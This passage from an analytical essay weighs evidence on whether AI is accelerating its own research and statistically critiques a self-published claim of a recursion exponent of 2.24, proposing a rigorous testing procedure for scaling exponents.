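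Steadily growing budgets and ordinary research could explain the trend without strong feedback from AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. It cites estimates that training compute has grown four- or fivefold each year and that algorithms have become three times as efficient each year. If greater efficiency counts the same as more compute, these trends would together add about 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the observed rise. This calculation is rough, partly because there is little information about compute since 2024.

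### Whether the feedback is strong enough

AI companies' own figures show that their researchers use AI much more than before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's figures that Claude, its AI system, writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic result in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. A chart described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late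 August.

These figures do not measure how much faster research is progressing, because code and computing are inputs to research. The companies that publish the figures also sell the tools.

A contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible offers a more direct test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4 percent per improvement. METR then let six AI models try to improve an already highly optimized version, but they made only small contributions.

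This result fits *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares AI agents to robots that help to pick the low-hanging fruit. Gains may be large at first and then run out. For example, suppose a training run consists of two equally costly processes, and AI can improve only one. Making that process 10 times cheaper makes the whole run 1.8 times cheaper, but making it 100 times cheaper makes the whole run only 2 times cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

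They also tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying three quantities:

- The return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year.
- The percentage increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index.
- The increase in the index from more efficient algorithms, about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency.

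Progress accelerates without more staff or compute if the product is above 1. The product is above 1 only if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15).

To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when studies had not established any clear gain from AI, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, though the engineers probably overestimated their gain. The product is therefore about 0.6, and reaching 1 would take roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

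A product below 1 corresponds to β below 1 in the growth equation. If staff and compute stopped growing and the feedback kept its present strength, algorithmic efficiency would therefore approach a power law in time. The measured trends look exponential because companies keep adding researchers and chips. Some of that growth is feedback too, since better AI brings in revenue that pays for more compute. The calculation leaves this out.

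The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs, and the METR note calls its calibration "very loose". Estimates of annual algorithmic progress range from less than threefold to tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. But METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2 to 4 percent per point over the same range.

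The feedback may also be getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, because recent models help researchers much more than early ones did. An average over 16 points could understate the value for the latest models. A randomized trial would measure this directly if it gave similar research teams successive models and the same compute, and tracked research progress instead of lines of code.

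## Testing a claimed recursion exponent of 2.24

In self-published research, Michael Darius Eastwood applies the growth-equation exponent 1/(1−β) to a much smaller loop, the reasoning of a single model. He calls his theory the ARC Principle, which is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks. His experiment on 12 mathematics problems gave an exponent of 2.24 for reasoning that builds on itself and about 0 for parallel reasoning. If these numbers were right, recursion would have a measurable exponent of its own.

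### The claim

Only abstracts of the work are readily available, on Synapse Social, a research paper aggregator. They omit the data and the derivation and do not specify which results would refute the theory, so readers can check only the figures in the abstracts.

Eastwood gave competition-level problems to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. He reports an exponent α of 2.24 for "sequential recursion", with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 3.0, and about 0 for "parallel recursion". The sequential method was 91.7 percent accurate with 412 tokens, and the parallel method was 66.7 percent accurate with 1,101 tokens. Eastwood thinks this confirms his core prediction that the sequential exponent is above 1 and the parallel exponent is below 1.

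In another abstract, for version 6.1 of the theory, Eastwood (2026) extends the principle to Google's Willow quantum chip, time crystals and the neuroscience project COGITATE. He announces a derivation of α = 1/(1−β) and 10 falsification criteria, but the abstract contains neither.

Eastwood claims priority from 8 December 2024 based on DKIM, a digital signature that mail servers attach to messages. Such a signature can show that a text existed on a certain date, but it would strengthen the experiment only if the text had also fixed the definition of α and the method of analysis before the data came in.

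The abstracts do not define the quantity that α describes. It could be the error rate, in which case doubling the reasoning would remove 79 percent of the errors. It could also be the odds of a right answer, which is nearly equivalent when errors are rare. It can't be accuracy itself, because if accuracy grew as the amount of reasoning to the power 2.24, a model at 91.7 percent would pass 100 percent after 4 percent more reasoning.

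Eastwood calls the comparison compute-matched, but the parallel method used 2.7 times as many tokens. It still did worse, so the mismatch does not explain the sequential method's advantage. The larger problem is that the abstract gives only one accuracy for each method, which cannot determine an exponent because an exponent describes how performance changes as reasoning grows.

### What 12 problems can establish

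If each method gave one scored answer per problem, 91.7 percent is 11 right answers out of 12 and 66.7 percent is 8, a difference of three answers.

Suppose first that the two methods had separate sets of problems. Of the 24 answers, 5 were wrong, 1 from the sequential method and 4 from the parallel one. There are 42,504 ways to choose which 5 answers are wrong, and 13,464 of them assign at least 4 to the same method. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 32 percent of the time. This is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, and researchers usually require one below 5 percent.

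If both methods were tested on the same 12 problems, only the ones that exactly one method solved help to compare them. The sequential method must have solved either all three of these problems or four of five. A fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided 25 percent of the time in the first case and 37.5 percent in the second, so the p-value is at least 0.25.

The error rates are equally uncertain. One failure in 12 gives an exact 95 percent interval of 0.2 to 38.5 percent, and four in 12 gives 9.9 to 65.1 percent, so the two intervals overlap widely. An exponent depends on ratios, and the upper end of the first interval is about 180 times its lower end. Even if the error rate at one budget were known exactly, measuring one failure in 12 at ten times that budget would give an interval for the exponent 2.3 wide, compared with 1.5 for Eastwood's.

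A single answer can also change the exponent a great deal. Suppose a model gets 4 of 12 answers wrong at one budget and 1 of 12 wrong at 1.857 times that budget. The exponent for the error rate is then ln 4/ln 1.857, or 2.24. With two wrong answers at the larger budget it would be 1.12, and with none it would be infinite.

Resampling shows the same issue. To estimate uncertainty, a researcher can repeatedly draw 12 problems at random from the original 12, with replacement, and recalculate the exponent each time. When the original set contains one failure, 35 percent of these samples contain none. If α describes the error rate, a 95 percent interval calculated this way has no upper limit. Eastwood's limit of 3.0 must therefore come from further data or from an assumption about the shape of the curve.

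The sequential method may still be better. If the true accuracies were 91.7 and 66.7 percent, a test with about 40 separate problems for each method would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Measuring an exponent takes many more problems, because it requires accurate error rates at several budgets.

### What the formula predicts

An α of 2.24 corresponds to a β of 0.55, and the interval of 1.5 to 3.0 corresponds to β between 0.33 and 0.67. Neither abstract gives a separately measured β to compare with these values.

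Estimating β from the same performance curve would not help. If U = R^α, then dU/dR = αR^(α-1), and substituting R = U^(1/α) gives

dU/dR = αU^(1-1/α)

This is the growth equation with β = 1 − 1/α. Every rising power law satisfies it, whether or not feedback produced the curve. It is therefore circular to calculate β from the curve and then recover α as 1/(1−β). The extension to physics and neuroscience has the same problem, because a formula with a free β can match a different exponent in every field.

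The parallel result does not fit the formula well either. Independent attempts have no feedback, so β should be 0, which gives an exponent of 1. An exponent near 0 would require a very large negative β, meaning that progress strongly obstructs further progress. A simpler explanation is that the method for choosing among the attempts soon stopped helping, as happens when a majority vote settles on a wrong answer.

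Eastwood also argues that if α exceeds 1, alignment properties embedded in a model's reasoning will scale with its capability, while external constraints will not. The experiment counted correct answers to mathematics problems and did not measure any alignment property, so it could not support this claim even with a much larger sample.

### An exponential that looks like a power law

More problems would reduce the noise, but a short range of budgets can produce a false exponent even without noise. Suppose that the error rate after n rounds of reasoning is exactly e^(-0.5n), so that each round removes 39 percent of the remaining errors. A researcher measures it at n = 2, 3 and 4 and fits a straight line to the logarithms of error and n. The fitted power law is

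error ≈ 1.014 n^(-1.43)

and its R-squared is 0.99.

| Rounds | True error | Power-law fit | Fit divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.377 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.223 | 0.211 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.135 | 0.140 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 0.0183 | 0.0519 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.000335 | 0.0193 | 58 |

Within the measured range, the fit is off by at most about 5 percent, but at n = 16 it is too high by a factor of nearly 60. With 12 problems, the expected numbers of errors at the first three points would be 4.4, 2.7 and 1.6, so random variation would hide the small discrepancies that might have warned the researcher.

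The exponent of 1.43 applies only to the chosen range. On a log-log plot, the slope of this exponential is −0.5n, so it steepens as n grows. The same fit gives an exponent of 2.86 at n = 4, 6 and 8, and 5.72 at n = 8, 12 and 16. Around n = 4.5, the slope is about −2.24. A process that loses a constant fraction of its errors in each round can therefore produce Eastwood's exponent of 2.24 if the measurements happen to cover the right range of n.

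Adding an offset doesn't fix this example. The formula E + A n^(-a) has three constants, so it fits these three points perfectly. But the fit has an exponent of 0.45 and an offset of −0.5, and it predicts an error rate of −16 percent at n = 16. Researchers need an offset when performance has a floor or ceiling, as with language-model loss, but they also need enough points to determine it.

### Rival curves

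A high R-squared shows that a power law fits the measured points closely, but other curves may fit them as well or better. The candidate curves differ most clearly in how their log-log slope changes as x, the amount of reasoning or another resource, increases.

| Curve | Formula | Size of the log-log slope as x grows |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | A x^(-a) | Constant |
| Power law with a floor | E + A x^(-a) | Shrinks toward zero |
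| Exponential | A e^(-cx) | Grows in proportion to x |
| Stretched exponential, s below 1 | A e^(-(cx)^s) | Grows as x^s |
| Logarithm | A − c ln x | Grows, and the error reaches zero at a finite x |
| Broken power law | Several power laws joined together | Moves from one value to another |

A stretched exponential is especially hard to distinguish from a power law because its slope changes very slowly when s is small. With s = 0.1, a tenfold increase in x makes the slope only 26 percent steeper. Barkeshli and colleagues compared their random-walk results with an ordinary exponential, but a stretched exponential would have been a stricter test.

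The fairest way to compare curves is to fit each one to results from small budgets or models and score its predictions on larger ones, so that fitting noise in the small-scale results doesn't improve its score. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a study of models that predict what a robot's camera will see next, uses this design. It fits four formulas to 47 checkpoints (saved versions) of models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters. It then compares their predictions with the losses of 33 checkpoints of larger models, 21 with 4 billion parameters and 12 with 8 billion. These 33 measurements cover only two new model sizes, and checkpoints at the same size are not fully independent.

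Many studies skip this step. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li et al., 2025) includes tables showing whether each study validated its fitted law. It marks Hestness et al. (2017) as validated, but not the 2024 version of Bahri et al.

### Broken power laws

Real curves sometimes follow one power law over part of the range and another later on. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues propose a formula for such curves. With one break it is

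y = a + b x^(-c₀) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c₁f)

The constant a is the level that the curve approaches, b is a coefficient, and c₀ is the exponent before the break, which comes near x = d. When x is far below d, the term in brackets is close to 1 and has little effect. When x is far above d, the term is close to (x/d)^(-c₁), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. For example, if c₀ = 0.2 and c₁ = 0.3, the exponent rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

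The constant f sets how gradual the change is. The middle four-fifths of the change spans an 81-fold range of x when f = 1, but only about a 1.6-fold range when f = 0.1. Each further break adds a bracketed term and three constants, so a curve with three breaks has 12 constants. *Towards Trustable Language Models* (2024) notes that the formula can also describe double descent, in which performance gets worse before it improves again. The curve does this when c₁ is negative and large enough in magnitude to reverse the slope.

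*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports that the formula extrapolates quite accurately and that most curves need few breaks. But no formula can locate a sharp break from data well below it. When x is a tenth of the break point d and f = 0.1, the ratio (x/d)^(1/f) is one ten-billionth, so the exponent after the break has almost no effect on measurements there. The formula can extrapolate accurately when the data already include the start of the change, or when no further break follows.

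For this reason, *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes methods that give a single best curve, and argues that extrapolations are inherently uncertain. A forecast should then be a range of possible continuations, which usually widens farther from the data.

With enough breaks, the formula can follow almost any smooth curve, including the exponential in the worked example. This makes it a useful alternative to compare with a claimed power law, but its fit is only weak support for a theory. If a claimed power law needs a break to fit, it no longer has a single exponent, and the researcher has to explain what changed at that point. A theory gains more support if it predicts where the break occurs, as the theory based on text statistics does when it ties a change in the data exponent to a change in how correlations fade.

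### Why tests for frequency distributions do not transfer

The best-known statistical test for power laws, from *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), concerns a different kind of data, which records how often different sizes occur among things such as earthquakes, power outages and city populations. A power law here means that the probability density of size x falls as x^(-α) above some minimum size x_min.

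Researchers had often tested this claim by fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues show that the resulting exponent can be badly wrong, and that even an accurate exponent is not enough to determine whether the data follow a power law. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also found that the common graphical methods give biased exponents. One difficulty is that the largest events are rare, so the bins on the right of the histogram contain only one or two events, or none, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

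The method of Clauset and colleagues works with the individual events instead of a histogram.

1. For a given x_min, they choose the exponent that makes the observed sizes most probable. For n events this maximum-likelihood estimate is α = 1 + n/Σ ln(x_i/x_min). If the logarithms average 0.5 over 100 events, α is 3, with a standard error of 0.2.
2. They repeat the estimate for different values of x_min and keep the one with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the observed and predicted shares of events below any size.
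3. They generate many artificial datasets from the fitted power law and fit each one in the same way. If nearly all of them lie closer to their own fits than the real data do, the power law is implausible.
4. They compare the probability of the data under the power law with its probability under rivals such as the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve.

Step 3 includes refitting because a curve fitted to a dataset lies closer to it than the true curve does. Standard tables assume the curve was chosen in advance, so using one to judge the real data's distance from its fitted curve would make the power law seem to fit better than it does.

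Shalizi's blog post *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012) recounts tests of 24 quantities that other researchers had described as power laws. In seven cases, the data ruled out a power law without any comparison with other distributions. In ten more, a power law fitted well, but so did other distributions. Only the power law for word frequency, known as Zipf's law, had good support, even though the testers had chosen where each tail began so as to give the power law its best chance. The data ruled out a log-normal distribution in only one of the 24 cases.

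Shalizi's main concern was extrapolation. Forest fires, solar flares and earthquakes fit a power law only when he and his colleagues added an exponential cutoff, which makes very large events far rarer. Two curves that agree over the observed sizes can therefore imply very different chances of a catastrophe. A fitted exponent for reasoning has the same weakness when used to predict performance at a much larger budget.

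The procedure can't be applied to a loss curve. It requires data in which x is random and the power law gives the probability of observing each value, as in a frequency distribution. In a scaling experiment, the researcher chooses x, such as model size, and measures a loss or an accuracy at each value. The distribution of model sizes therefore contains no information about the exponent, and there is no set of random sizes from which to calculate a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance.

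Probabilities must add up to 1, so α and x_min determine the coefficient of a frequency distribution. A scaling law has a free coefficient and usually a free offset, which can compensate for errors in the exponent. Writing down its likelihood also requires a separate assumption about how measurements scatter around the curve. Fitting a straight line by least squares is reasonable if the offset is known and the scatter in the logarithms is independent and equally large at every point, so the warning about histograms does not make every log-log regression invalid.

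For accuracy, it is natural to assume that the curve gives the probability that each answer is right. The likelihood then uses the numbers of right and wrong answers directly. Unlike a log-log fit, it can include a budget at which the model made no errors, and it gives less weight to an error rate based on 12 answers than to one based on 1,000. Artificial datasets and comparisons with rival curves work as before.

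The original method could still test theories that start from frequencies. For instance, Michaud and colleagues estimated skill frequencies from the sizes of token groups, which are the kind of data Clauset and colleagues designed their test for. The test would need adjusting if the grouping method made the sizes depend on one another.

### A procedure for testing an exponent

These considerations lead to a general procedure for any claimed exponent, whether the resource is parameters, data or reasoning.

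1. Fix the variables in advance. The researcher should state what is on each axis, how to count it, which formula to fit and which runs to exclude before seeing the results. Otherwise there are many ways to reach a desired exponent, such as switching from accuracy to odds or from tokens to rounds.

2. Cover a wide range. Over a factor of two, almost any smooth curve resembles a power law. A range of at least 100, with several points in each factor of ten, gives the curvature of a rival a chance to appear.

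3. Include an offset or a ceiling. If 1 percent of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, even a perfect model will have an error rate of about 1 percent, and leaving out that floor would lower the fitted exponent. The number of budgets has to exceed the number of constants comfortably, or the offset will simply absorb the misfit.

4. Compare rival curves on held-out points. The held-out points should be the largest budgets, because random omissions test only whether a curve can fill gaps. The comparison should include an exponential approach to a plateau, which is the form that several studies of repeated reasoning found.

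5. Resample problems as well as runs. Ten runs on each of 12 problems are not 120 independent measurements, since a problem the model can never solve will fail all ten times. Resampling whole problems first, and then runs within each problem, includes both sources of uncertainty. Barkeshli and colleagues caution about a related gap in their own results. The spread they report between exponents from different curves leaves out the uncertainty of each individual fit.

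6. Vary the window. The researcher should refit the curve after removing the smallest budgets and then after removing the largest. A true power law gives the same exponent each time, within its margin of error, whereas the exponential in the worked example gave 1.43, 2.86 and 5.72.

7. Control for tokens and compute. Equal tokens do not mean equal compute when one method uses longer chains. Reporting results at equal tokens and again at equal compute shows whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

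8. Change the supposed cause. If recursion produces the exponent, weakening the recursion should change the exponent by a predicted amount. A good fit alone can't provide this evidence.

9. Extrapolate before measuring. The researcher should publish a prediction, with an interval, for a budget that nobody has tried. This differs from holding out existing data, which an analyst may already have seen and may have used, even unintentionally, when choosing the formula.

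A claim that passes the first seven steps has established a curve, but it must also pass the last two to connect the curve to its supposed cause and show that it extends beyond the data.

### A fair test of Eastwood's claim

An exponent as large as 2.24 is unusually easy to test, because it implies that errors almost disappear within a few doublings of the reasoning budget. Suppose DeepSeek R1 gets 500 of 1,000 problems wrong using 1,000 reasoning tokens per problem. The table shows how many errors would remain at larger budgets if the error rate followed a power law with this exponent and no floor.

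| Tokens per problem | Exponent 2.24 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2,000 | 106 | 250 | 354 |
| 4,000 | 22 | 125 | 250 |
| 8,000 | 5 | 63 | 177 |
| 16,000 | 1 | 31 | 125 |

With 1,000 problems, the three curves are far apart after one doubling. But if the curve is steep, the model soon makes too few errors to measure, so the experiment would need harder problems to cover a 100-fold range. A practical design would use several sets of problems with checkable numerical answers, at difficulty levels fixed in advance. The problems would need to be new, because a model may have seen published competition problems in training. Eastwood would first have to confirm that α describes the error rate, or name another quantity. Each difficulty level would also need its own curve, because mixing difficulties could itself create a power law.

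In the sequential condition, the model would continue one chain of reasoning up to the budget and then have to answer. In the parallel condition, it would divide the same compute among independent chains of 1,000 tokens and take a majority vote. The researchers would also record whether any chain was right, since an exponent near 0 for the vote might mean that voting failed to select correct answers, not that the chains produced too few. They would repeat the parallel condition with other chain lengths, in case 1,000 tokens is too short for some problems. With ten runs per problem, the two main conditions would use about 620 million tokens across the five budgets in the table.

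A third condition would vary the recursion by letting the model reason for the full budget while seeing only the question and its most recent 4,000, 2,000 or 1,000 tokens. If the exponent comes from building on earlier work, it should fall toward the parallel value as the model loses access to that work. However, DeepSeek R1 did not train with its earlier reasoning hidden, so it might do worse because the format is unfamiliar. Training small models from scratch with each limit would avoid this problem.

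Testing the formula α = 1/(1−β) requires a separate measurement of β. Researchers could give the model partial solutions to the same problem, all 2,000 tokens long but of different quality, and let it continue each one for 500 tokens. They would measure quality as the inverse of the model's error rate when it answers from that point, the same definition the main experiment uses for capability. If β is 0.55, a partial solution of twice the quality should gain about 1.46 times as much from the additional tokens. Because every partial solution has the same length, this measurement does not reuse the curve of performance against tokens. Researchers could then predict α before running the largest budgets.

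To pass, the claim would need a sequential exponent above 1 in every window, a parallel exponent below 1, and a power law that predicted results at the largest budgets better than the alternatives did. The measured β would also have to predict the sequential exponent, which should fall as the researchers hide more of the model's earlier reasoning from it. A sequential exponent clearly below 1 would refute Eastwood's core prediction. If the exponent exceeded 1 but did not change when the researchers hid the earlier reasoning, recursion would not be its cause.
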